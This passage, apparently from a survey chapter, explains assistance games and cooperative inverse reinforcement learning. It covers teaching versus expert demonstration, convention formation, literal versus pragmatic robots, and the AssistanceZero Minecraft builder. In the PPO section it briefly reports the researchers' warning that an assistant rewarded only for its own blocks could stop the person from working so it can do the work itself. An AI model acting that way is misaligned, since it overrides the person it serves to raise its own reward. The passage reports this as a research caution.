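Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-move game to show that expert behaviour can be a suboptimal way to teach. A person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot's prior for $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The person moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

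A person who ignored the robot would compare $2(1-\theta)$ for two staples, 1 for one of each, and $2\theta$ for two paperclips. Two staples are best if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. One of each is never the single best choice, since all three options tie when θ is exactly 0.5.

Now suppose the robot expects this behaviour. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, which are worth 67.5 on average, while 50 of each item would be worth 50. Likewise, if it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, while 90 of either item would be worth 45.

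A person who can predict these responses compares the totals for both moves:

| The person makes | The robot then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | $92\theta$ |

Making one of each is better than making two staples when $51 > 92(1-\theta)$, or θ > 41/92, and better than making two paperclips when θ < 51/92. The person should therefore make one of each when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49, the person's own output is worth 0.02 less than two staples, but the robot's output is worth 50 instead of 45.9.

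The robot does not need to change its responses once it knows that the person is teaching. If the person makes one of each, the robot can now infer that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, but the mean is still 0.5, so making 50 of each is still best. If the person makes two staples, the mean of θ falls to 0.22, which makes 90 staples an even better choice. Neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

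The average benefit of teaching is small. The pair earns 69 on average without teaching and 69.27 with it, and would earn only 69.28 if the robot knew θ from the start. For most values of θ, the robot already learns enough from the person's expert behaviour, so teaching matters only in the 11 percent of cases where θ is near the middle.

### Teaching a robot that expects an expert

The paperclip example also shows that a person can usefully teach a robot that doesn't expect to be taught. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a larger problem, in which a simulated person steers a robot around a grid for the first half of an episode. The robot then starts from a random cell and moves on its own. The reward is a weighted sum of features that are strongest at known points on the grid. The robot has to learn the weights, using a standard IRL method that assumes the person is only trying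 to collect reward.

Calculating the best demonstration exactly would again mean solving a POMDP, so the simulated teacher uses an approximation. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the feature totals along a trajectory $\tau$, and let $\phi_\theta$ be the totals that the robot would expect from a person with reward parameter θ. The teacher picks the trajectory that maximises

$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

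The first term is the reward collected along the trajectory. The second penalises trajectories that would mislead the robot about θ, and $\eta$ sets the balance between them. In one example with two areas of high reward, an expert goes straight to the better area and stays there, so the robot learns where the maximum is but little else. The teacher visits both areas, so the robot also learns about the second one.

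Across 500 random rewards, with either three or ten features, the robot had lower regret and estimated the reward more accurately after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's. The teacher did best when the robot expected moderate noise. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any demonstration, and one that expects perfect behaviour predicts the same trajectory for many different rewards, so the teacher can't show it which reward is right.

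### Removing the exponential factor

The coordinator's POMDP has few states but many actions, because each rule $\delta$ counts as a separate action. A rule assigns one of the $|A^H|$ actions to each of the $|\Theta|$ rewards, so there are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ rules. With five actions and ten rewards, there are $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, rules. If the robot also has five actions, the coordinator must choose from almost 49 million combinations of rule and robot action at every step.

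Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through the rules. Their planner considers one contingent plan for the robot at a time. The plan specifies the robot's action $a_R$ now and how it will continue after each action the person might take. Let $V_{a_H}(s',\theta)$ be the value of the robot's continuation after $a_H$ if θ is the true reward parameter. The value of $a_H$ to the person is then

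$$Q_H(s, \theta, a_H) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)\, V_{a_H}(s', \theta)$$

The person knows θ and can take the action with the highest value. The planner finds this action separately for each θ, which gives the best rule for a given plan. With five actions and ten rewards, it compares 50 values instead of 9,765,625 rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal and that this change reduces the time and memory needed for each step of exact dynamic programming by a factor of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$.

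They tested the method on a cooking game in which the person and the robot earn a reward of 1 for preparing the recipe the person wants. With two ingredients, the times to find the optimal policy were:

| Possible recipes | Searching all rules | Malik and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

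With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds, while the standard one had not finished after two hours. The same change improves approximate solvers. After an hour on the game with five ingredients, a standard point-based solver had found no plan with any value, while the modified version found the best possible value for games with up to seven ingredients. The largest game solved had about ten billion states.

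The robot's own contingent plans still multiply as the horizon grows, so the method does not remove the PSPACE-hardness described in the previous section. It does allow for people who make mistakes, because the planner can replace the person's best action with a Boltzmann choice based on $Q_H$, which already takes the robot's response into account. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) had earlier combined CIRL with models from cognitive science in a similar way. It calls a person who teaches "pedagogic" and a robot that expects to be taught "pragmatic".

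### Soup, sandwiches and conventions

In one of Malik and colleagues' games, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with meat while the person makes their first move. Someone who wants soup and ignores the robot's uncertainty could start with any ingredient, and someone who wants a sandwich could start with meat or bread. If the robot sees bread, it still doesn't know which recipe to help with.

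In the optimal solution, a person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing on the first turn. Waiting would waste time for someone working alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the person does not want soup. In games with three ingredients, pairs that used the optimal solution always prepared the right recipe, whereas pairs in which the person did not teach failed up to half the time.

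But other solutions may work equally well. Suppose each player has two turns, which leaves time to wait once when making a sandwich. The following three conventions then always produce the right meal:

| Convention | First move if the person wants soup | First move if the person wants a sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tomatoes | Wait |
| 2 | Tomatoes | Bread |
| 3 | Bread | Wait |

Bread means "sandwich" in the second convention and "soup" in the third. If a person who wants a sandwich follows the second convention and the robot follows the third, the sandwich will end up with tomatoes in it. The coordinator avoids this problem by giving both players their instructions, but real people and robots have no coordinator.

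The losses from such a mismatch can be severe. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning which of several options is best. If the person uses their actions purely as a code for telling the robot what to do, the pair can learn as well as possible. But if the robot decodes those actions differently from how the person encodes them, it can do arbitrarily badly.

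### Reaching a convention in one round

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac suggest a way for both players to reach the same convention independently. They start from the behaviour of a person who ignores the robot, then work out how a robot should respond, how a person should teach that robot, and how a second robot should interpret the teaching. In some games, this single round of reasoning is enough to find an optimal solution.

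In their example, a person and a robot each add one block to a stack of two, and the person moves first. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

Suppose that the robot assumes the person is an expert who ignores it and never makes mistakes. Someone who wants the wide shape has to place a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can place a block at the side or on top, and does each half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the wide shape is $b$ and it sees a block at the side, its new belief is

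$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because the belief cannot rise further even if the robot assumes the person is perfectly rational. If $b$ is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2. The robot then responds to a block at the side by placing one on top, which completes the tall shape. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and puts its own block at the side. A person who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it.

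The problem occurs whenever an action is optimal for more than one goal. If the person has $k$ optimal actions for the true goal and $m$ for the only alternative, the ceiling is $mb/(mb + k(1-b))$.

To see how teaching breaks the ceiling, let $b$ be 0.2. After a block at the side, the robot's belief in the wide shape is 1/3, so it expects to earn 0.67 by placing its own block at the side and 1.33 by placing it on top. Suppose that the robot is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$. It then places its block at the side 34 percent of the time. After a block on top, it knows that the person wants the tall shape, and it wrongly puts its own block on top only 12 percent of the time. A person who anticipates these responses expects the following rewards:

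| The person places a block | If they want the wide shape | If they want the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Each shape now has a different best action. Someone who wants the wide shape places a block at the side, and someone who wants the tall shape places one on top. A second robot that expects this teaching can identify the shape with certainty from the person's first move and choose the correct final block.

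The calculation depends on the first robot's occasional mistakes. If that robot always took its best action, it would complete the tall shape after either move, so the person would have no reason to prefer one move and no convention would emerge. If the first robot is nearly perfect, the person has only a very small preference, and the second robot can rely on it only if the person is extremely careful. With $\beta = 1$ for the first robot, a block at the side raises the second robot's belief in the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.71 if the person's $\beta$ is 5, and to 0.95 if it is 10.

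Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game under two conditions:

- The best teaching actions for each goal must not overlap with those for any other goal. This requires at least as many actions as goals.
- Teaching must be free. Every signalling action must also be part of a plan that earns as much as the pair could earn if the robot already knew the goal.

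The first condition means that the robot knows the goal after one action, and the second means that the pair has lost nothing by then. The pair therefore does as well as one in which both players know the goal from the start, and no pair can do better than that. QMDP's assumption that uncertainty will disappear after the current step is therefore correct in these games. Given the values for each known goal, an algorithm can check the conditions and find the solution in time proportional to $|\Theta||A^H||A^R|$.

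The paperclip game fails both conditions. It has three actions for infinitely many values of θ, and at θ = 0.49 the person has to give up 0.02 of reward to send the right signal. Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work any games in which one action signals several goals. They tested their method only on the block task, with calculations instead of human participants.

### Learning a convention by playing repeatedly

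A pair that cannot work out a convention in advance may be able to learn one from experience. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a person and an assistant who play for $T$ rounds. The person has a preference θ, which may change from round to round. In each round, the person takes an action, and the assistant, who sees the action but not θ, responds. Both then see the reward.

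Even with complete information about the game, finding the best convention is hard. Suppose the person has two gestures and the assistant can bring one of several trays, each with a different selection of snacks. The person can ask for at most two different trays, so the best convention uses the pair most likely to contain a snack the person wants. With many gestures and trays, this is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard.

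Each extra tray adds less when the person can already call for many others. Because of these diminishing returns, an efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best convention's reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee more in the long run, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

They also give learning algorithms for both players. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall from the 63 percent benchmark grows like $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. The person's algorithm works out a good convention from past preferences and rarely changes it. The assistant learns a separate response to each of the person's actions and adapts quickly when the convention changes. If the two agree beforehand on a code the person can use to communicate a new convention, the shortfall grows only like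 $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Reducing the average shortfall per round to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds without the code and 100 times as many with it.

These guarantees hold only if the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on how the players behave. Suppose there are three equally valuable preferences and two signals, and an adversary picks each preference after studying the previous rounds. The adversary can limit the players to succeeding in half the rounds, while the best convention in hindsight would have succeeded in at least two thirds, so the gap grows in proportion to $T$.

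The model differs from active IRL in two important ways. The assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas the learners in earlier sections had to infer it from behaviour. Each preference also lasts for only one exchange, so the players learn what each action means rather than what the person wants over a long task. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions with a fixed preference as an open problem. Their guarantees also assume the person follows the prescribed algorithm, which real people may not do.

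### Do people teach as the models expect?

People change their demonstrations when they are teaching. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) describe two experiments they first presented in 2016. In the first, participants walked to one of three goals on a grid. Two of these goals had a route that made the destination clearer. Participants who had to show a partner the reward's location took such a route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for participants who only had to reach it.

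The second experiment used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty of 2 points per step, which made eight possible reward functions. Participants who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those whose bonus also depended on how well an observer learned made detours through several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. A standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards more accurately from these participants, even though it assumed they were not teaching.

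It is less clear whether a robot should expect teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is not teaching is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass. Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes that the person is not teaching, raises its belief that the grass is forbidden to 2/3. A pragmatic robot, which assumes that the person is teaching, becomes certain. If the person was not teaching, the pragmatic robot's conclusion is far too strong.

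Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is at least as harmful as the opposite one in any game with a shared reward. Write $U$ for the reward of each pairing:

$$U(\text{teacher, pragmatic}) \ge U(\text{teacher, literal}) \ge U(\text{non-teacher, literal}) \ge U(\text{non-teacher, pragmatic})$$

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a teacher. The second holds because, with a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as a person who doesn't teach. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a person who doesn't teach. A designer who is unsure whether the person is teaching therefore risks less with a literal robot.

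Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. The literal robot identified the reward at least as accurately as the pragmatic one even when participants were trying to teach, although the difference for those participants was not statistically significant. The pragmatic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers behaved differently. The teaching model fit better than the literal one for only 70 percent of the participants asked to teach, while the literal model fit better for 89.7 percent of those who were not.

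Mixing teachers and non-teachers in these proportions reduced the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90 percent in simulation. That was still higher than the literal robot's, so other, unidentified differences between people and the model must have mattered too. Allowing for people who only sometimes teach made the model much better at predicting demonstrations, but did not help the robot infer rewards.

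Milli and Dragan give a small example in which a model that predicts demonstrations better leads to worse inferences about rewards. Three demonstrations come from people with reward A and six from people with reward B. In each group, a third of the demonstrations show an ambiguous action and the rest show an action that reveals the reward. Under a model with exactly these frequencies, the ambiguous action provides no evidence about the reward, so a robot with an even prior gives the true reward a probability of 1/2 in each of the three ambiguous cases, or 0.125 for all three together. Another model wrongly predicts the ambiguous action from two thirds of the people with reward B. The observed demonstrations are four times less likely under this model, but the robot gives the true rewards a joint probability of 0.148. The inaccurate model helps because it compensates for the even prior, which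 is wrong because reward B is twice as common as reward A.

Malik and colleagues compared different pairings in simulated cooking games with three ingredients and four recipes. The table gives the percentage of games in which each pair prepared the right recipe.

| Simulated person | Robot expects a perfect teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a perfect non-teacher | Robot expects a noisy non-teacher |
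|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect teacher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Noisy teacher | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| Perfect non-teacher | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Noisy non-teacher | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

The person's behaviour mattered much more than what the robot assumed about it. When the person was teaching, robots that assumed a perfect demonstrator who wasn't teaching did as well as robots that assumed a teacher.

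Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people played with both a pragmatic and a literal robot, and knew which was which. The pragmatic robot clearly did better only in games with five recipes, the most in the study, but ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved similarly with both. One had tried to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible with either.

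### Average reward and control

In reply to Milli and Dragan's objection, Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what the person does, whether or not its model of the person is accurate, and that this gives the person more control over the outcome. The block task with $b = 0.2$ shows how both arguments can be right. The table gives the percentage of games that end with the right shape when the person and the robot carry out their policies without random mistakes.

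| Person | Robot | Wants the wide shape (20% of people) | Wants the tall shape (80% of people) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Pragmatic | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Teacher | Literal | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Non-teacher | Literal | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Non-teacher | Pragmatic | 100 | 50 | 60 |

The results follow Milli and Dragan's ranking. The literal robot does better with people who don't teach, but only because it builds the more popular shape every time. The pragmatic robot lets everyone get the shape they want, provided they know which action to take. In this example, it succeeds more often than the literal robot if more than half of people teach. If 70 percent teach, as in Milli and Dragan's data, the pragmatic robot would succeed in 88 percent of games and the literal robot in 80 percent. That calculation treats the other 30 percent as perfect non-teachers, and the coloured-tile experiment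 suggests that real people differ from the model in other ways too.

The advantage of control is greater when someone uses the same robot repeatedly. A person who wants the tall shape but gets the wide one can try placing a block on top next time. With the literal robot, a person who wants the wide shape will never get it, whichever of the two actions they try.

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, and people can also learn to teach better. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, gave novices guidance on how to teach a robot a motor skill with only eight demonstrations. The guidance improved the robot's performance by 89 percent on the skill the novices had practised teaching, and by 70 percent on skills they had not.

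## A Minecraft assistant facing 10^400 possible goals

Most assistance games solved by 2025 had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues tried approximate planning on a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant in this game helps a person build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan.

### The building game

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell contains air or one of nine kinds of block. At every step, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 actions if every cell and block type is counted separately, although only a few are possible at any moment. The reward parameter θ is the finished house, meaning the correct contents of every cell. The person knows θ, while the assistant sees only the world and what the person does. The houses come from an earlier study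 in which people built whatever they liked. Training and testing use different houses.

The reward depends on the edit distance $d(s,\theta)$, the smallest number of blocks that the players would have to place or break to turn the current world into the house. Both players receive the amount by which this distance falls:

$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta)$$

A correct block gives a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gives −1. If an action has probability $q$ of being correct, its expected immediate reward is $2q - 1$, which is positive only when $q$ is above one half. Some jobs pass that threshold early. For example, once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig out the inside without knowing anything about the roof.

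Over an episode, these rewards add up to the total fall in edit distance. If the players finish the house, the undiscounted sum is the same no matter who placed the blocks or how many mistakes they had to fix. The assistant raises the reward by getting the work done sooner, or by getting more of it done before time runs out. With the discount factor of 0.95, a correct block is worth 2.8 times as much if placed 20 steps earlier.

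### Why the standard method learned to do nothing

With a fixed simulated person, the game becomes a single-agent POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried to solve it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning method. PPO plays many episodes and makes an action more likely if the rewards that followed it were better than expected. It has no model of what will happen next. PPO easily learned to build houses it could see, but it barely helped when the house was hidden.

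One problem is that the reward is noisy. The assistant shares it with the person, whose blocks also count, so the score depends partly on actions the assistant can only influence indirectly. Even a sensible guess about the house sometimes lowers the reward by 1, and these fluctuations accumulate over a long episode. Early in training, the assistant knows nothing about the house and is usually wrong. The clearest pattern is therefore that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose reward, so the assistant learns to build almost nothing.

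PPO also had to learn from this one noisy score both to predict the house accurately and to act on its predictions. Neither skill is useful without the other, so an assistant that has stopped building gets little training signal to improve either.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried several remedies. One rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which reduces the noise but changes the aim. They warn that such an assistant could gain by stopping the person from working so that it can do the work itself. Another added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. With both changes, the assistant built 7.2 percent of the house, the best result among the 21 variants in their most detailed comparison. The worst variant contributed −14.4 percent, meaning it did more damage than good. Also training the best variant to predict the house reduced its contribution to 2.8 percent. PPO had no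 way to plan with these predictions.

### Predicting the house and the person

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can work out the result of any sequence of moves from the rules of the game. A Minecraft assistant can't, because both the person's next action and the reward for a block depend on θ. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict them. Its network takes in the history of the episode and has four outputs, called heads:

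- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total future reward.
- The reward-parameter head gives, for every cell, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
- The human-action head gives the probability of each action the person might take next.

The reward-parameter head outputs a compressed belief about θ. A full belief would need a probability for each of the $10^{400}$ houses, but the head produces only 11,000 numbers, ten for each of the 1,100 cells. These are enough to calculate the expected reward of the next action, because the reward counts blocks individually.

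The compression leaves out how cells depend on one another. Suppose the walls are either all stone or all wood, with equal probability. The head gives stone a probability of 0.5 in every wall cell, as it would if a separate coin toss decided each block. The network represents the dependence through how its predictions change. Once the person places a stone block, the network makes a new prediction from the longer history and can raise the probability of stone in all the walls at once.

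### Searching without knowing θ

To choose an action, the assistant simulates possible futures one at a time. Each simulation starts from the current history $h$ and goes through the following steps:

1. The search picks the assistant action $a_R$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a_R) + c\,\pi(a_R \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{a} N(h,a)}}{1 + N(h,a_R)}$$

   where $Q$ is the average return from earlier simulations of that action, $\pi$ is the policy head's probability and $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action. The second term favours promising actions that the search has rarely tried.

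2. The search draws an action for the person from the human-action head and works out the new state of the world, which gives a longer history $h'$.

3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses.

4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not seen before. The network evaluates that history, and the search uses the result to update $Q$ for the actions that led there.

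The third step treats the two players differently. Write $R_H$ and $R_R$ for the rewards from the person's and the assistant's blocks. The estimate is

$$\hat R = \sum_\theta \hat p(\theta \mid h')\,R_H(s,a_H;\theta) + \sum_\theta \hat p(\theta \mid h)\,R_R(s,a_R;\theta)$$

The search evaluates a block the person places using the prediction made afterward, because the person knows the house and their choice of block is evidence about it. The assistant doesn't know the house, so its own block adds no such evidence, and the search can use the prediction made before it was placed.

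The assistant then favours the actions the search tried most often. It runs 100 simulations per step in training. When playing with people it runs 20, which is roughly the most an older graphics card can run in real time.

### Training the four heads

Laidlaw and colleagues train the network on games with a simulated person. In each of 500 rounds, the assistant plays 64 steps in each of 256 copies of the game, for a total of about 8.2 million steps. After each round, the network adjusts its parameters to reduce

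$$\lambda_1 D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{search}} \,\Vert\, \pi) + \lambda_2 (\hat V - G)^2 - \lambda_3 \log \hat p(\theta) + \lambda_4 D_{\text{KL}}(\hat p(\theta) \,\Vert\, \hat p_{\text{old}}(\theta)) - \lambda_5 \log \hat p(a_H)$$

averaged over steps. The first term moves the policy head towards the search's choices ($D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two distributions). The second moves the value head towards $G$, the discounted reward that actually followed. The third and fifth terms reward the network for giving a high probability to the true house and to the person's actual next action. The simulator knows both, so these heads have a definite right answer to learn from at every step, even if the assistant builds nothing.

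The fourth term keeps the network's predictions close to those it made during play, because otherwise the network fits the most recent houses too closely. In a smaller test, removing this term reduced the share of the house that the assistant built from 25.2 to 18.1 percent. Removing the network's memory of earlier steps reduced that share to about zero, as expected, since the evidence about θ is spread over the whole history.

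The main comparison used 1,000 episodes with houses that no assistant had seen in training. The simulated person imitated human players.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Blocks placed or broken by the person | House built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| PPO without memory | 72.4 | 200 | 2.2 |
| … and rewarded only for its own blocks | 74.0 | 200 | 3.5 |
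| … and trained to choose block types | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |
| AssistanceZero without search during play | 80.2 | 158 | 27.3 |

With AssistanceZero, the person did 21 percent less work and the pair completed more of the house. The last row shows that searching during play has no measurable benefit. By the end of training, the policy head chooses actions as well as the search does, so AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play.

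### Choosing a simulated person

An assistant trained in simulation learns to interpret a simulated person's actions, but real people may behave differently. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 episodes of five people building houses, and in half of the episodes an experienced player acted as the assistant. They used the recordings to compare eight models of human behaviour. Two models learned to build by maximising reward, three learned to copy the recordings, and three used a method called piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but favours those to which the copying model assigns high probability.

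The table gives the best copying and piKL models, which used all the recordings. Cross entropy, measured here on people building alone, is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to what they did.

| Human model | Cross entropy | House completed after 10 minutes (%) | After 20 minutes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99 | 100 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Copying | 1.89 | 41 | 71 |
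| piKL | 1.98 | 75 | 91 |
| Real people | – | 80 | 95 |

The reward-maximising models built too fast and predicted people's actions badly. The copying model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors built up, so it fell behind people. After the researchers tuned the balance between reward and imitation, the piKL model predicted actions almost as well as the copying model and worked at nearly the human pace.

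This result matters for other active IRL methods because the PPO model, which was trained with a bonus for randomness, is approximately Boltzmann-rational. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst. They report only one noise setting, so a Boltzmann model with a different amount of noise might have done better. But in this game, 18 recorded episodes were evidently a better guide to human behaviour than the usual Boltzmann formula.

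The piKL model plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so the simulated person is not a deliberate teacher in the previous section's sense. However, half the recordings the model draws on come from people who had a helper.

### Tests against other assistants and with real players

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained more like today's language models. The first learned from 10,000 episodes to predict a simulated builder's actions without access to the goal, much as a code-completion tool learns from finished programs. The second started from the first and learned to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recordings, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

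The piKL person needed 245 blocks alone, 240 and 241 with the two assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26 percent of the house. However, the fine-tuned assistant had only nine episodes of expert help to imitate, whereas AssistanceZero could practise for millions of steps. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next step for language models, because people would find it hard to judge a Minecraft move in isolation.

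Sixteen people then played the game. Each built a house once for practice and then four more times, in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. The houses differed between participants, and none of the assistants had seen them before. Participants didn't know which assistant they were playing with.

Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The expert also had to infer the intended house from the participant's actions, so the assistant could have inferred more from the same kind of evidence.

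### Guessing and being corrected

The assistant can't ask questions. Some of its most useful behaviour involves only inference, as when it watches someone start a roof and continues the pattern while they work elsewhere. It also learns from corrections. In one case, it built the stone walls a block too high, and after the person broke one of the extra blocks, it helped break the rest. Its mistake led to the informative correction, but that doesn't mean it built the walls too high in order to learn the right height.

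AssistanceZero can in principle plan to gain information, even though its reward contains no bonus for doing so. Each simulated action by the person changes the predicted house, and the assistant's later actions in that simulation can use the new prediction. An assistant action that is likely to prompt a revealing response from the person therefore gets credit for the better building that follows, which it would not get under QMDP.

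Two things limit this planning. One hundred simulations don't reach far into a game with so many actions, so the search depends heavily on the value head beyond the next few steps. Episodes can last 1,500 steps, but the discount factor of 0.95 reduces a reward 90 steps away to 1 percent of its value, so the assistant has almost no reason to find out about the roof while it is still working on the foundation.

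The reward also penalizes wrong guesses lightly. The pair loses 1 when the assistant places a wrong block, but earns 1 back when the person breaks it. If that happens ten steps later, the discounted loss is $1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$. The reward counts the person's effort in breaking the block only as a delay to other work, so the assistant may guess more often than a person would like.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not test whether the assistant ever acts in order to learn. They could do so by training a version whose predictions stay fixed within each search, so that it could learn from the person but not plan to do so. If this version did equally well, the original's success would come from inference alone. Ghose and colleagues' kitchen robot deliberately steers people, but it starts with a list of 30 recipes.

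In Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, the assistant explicitly compares asking a question with making an attempt that the user can correct. If $R_{\text{act}}(b)$ is the expected reward from acting on belief $b$, the value of an attempt is

$$V_{\text{act}}(b) = R_{\text{act}}(b) + \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{act}}(b') - C\big]$$

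where $b'$ is the belief after the user's response and $C$ is what a correction costs the user. If the user accepts the attempt, the conversation ends and there is no further reward. The assistant asks only if a question has a higher value than this. Unlike the Minecraft reward, the formula charges directly for the user's effort.

### Beyond a known collection of houses

There is no proof of how close AssistanceZero comes to the optimal policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe it as "empirically performant" and note that learning to play such games with a guarantee of optimality remained an open problem. Their own guarantees apply to a much simpler game. Even an exact solution to the Minecraft POMDP would be optimal only for the simulated person, and an assistant and a person who could agree on signals in advance might do better.

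Inferring the goal is also easier than the number $10^{400}$ suggests. If every cell were equally likely to contain any of the ten block types, independently of the others, the blocks the person had placed would give no information about the remaining cells. Any block the assistant placed would then have an expected immediate reward of 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, so the best assistant would let the person do all the building. AssistanceZero can help because houses have walls, floors and roofs, and it has learned what these usually look like. The test houses were new but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the results don't show how well it would help someone build a bridge.

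Two later systems work without a fixed set of goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) uses a language model to propose goals during a conversation and estimate which are most likely. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) also uses the person's physical actions as evidence, and its robot asks a question only when it needs to. The assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) completes the obvious parts of a task to increase the user's influence over what happens next, without inferring a goal.

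A wrong model of the human does less harm when people can undo the assistant's mistakes. In the block-stacking task from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the robot's last block could complete the wrong shape before the person had a chance to object. A Minecraft player can break a wrong block, and the assistant has the rest of the episode to use what it has learned.

Assistance games also assume that both players want the same thing. Someone learning to build may not benefit from an assistant that finishes the house quickly. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) therefore give the two players different rewards. The learner wants to do well now, while the coach wants the learner to do well alone later. The hidden quantity is the learner's skill, which changes as the coach helps or steps back. In a 33-person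 study of simulated drone racing, 40 minutes of training with this coach cut lap times by 27.9 percent on average, compared with 11.3 and 6.2 percent for two other coaching methods.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying their approach to language models by treating messages as actions and a written description of the user's task as θ. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains assistants in much this way. The judge receives a summary of what the user wants, taken from a real conversation, while the assistant has to infer it from the messages. As in Minecraft, the assistant trains with a simulated person, so it can be less helpful to real users if they behave differently.

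## Language models that must decide whether to ask

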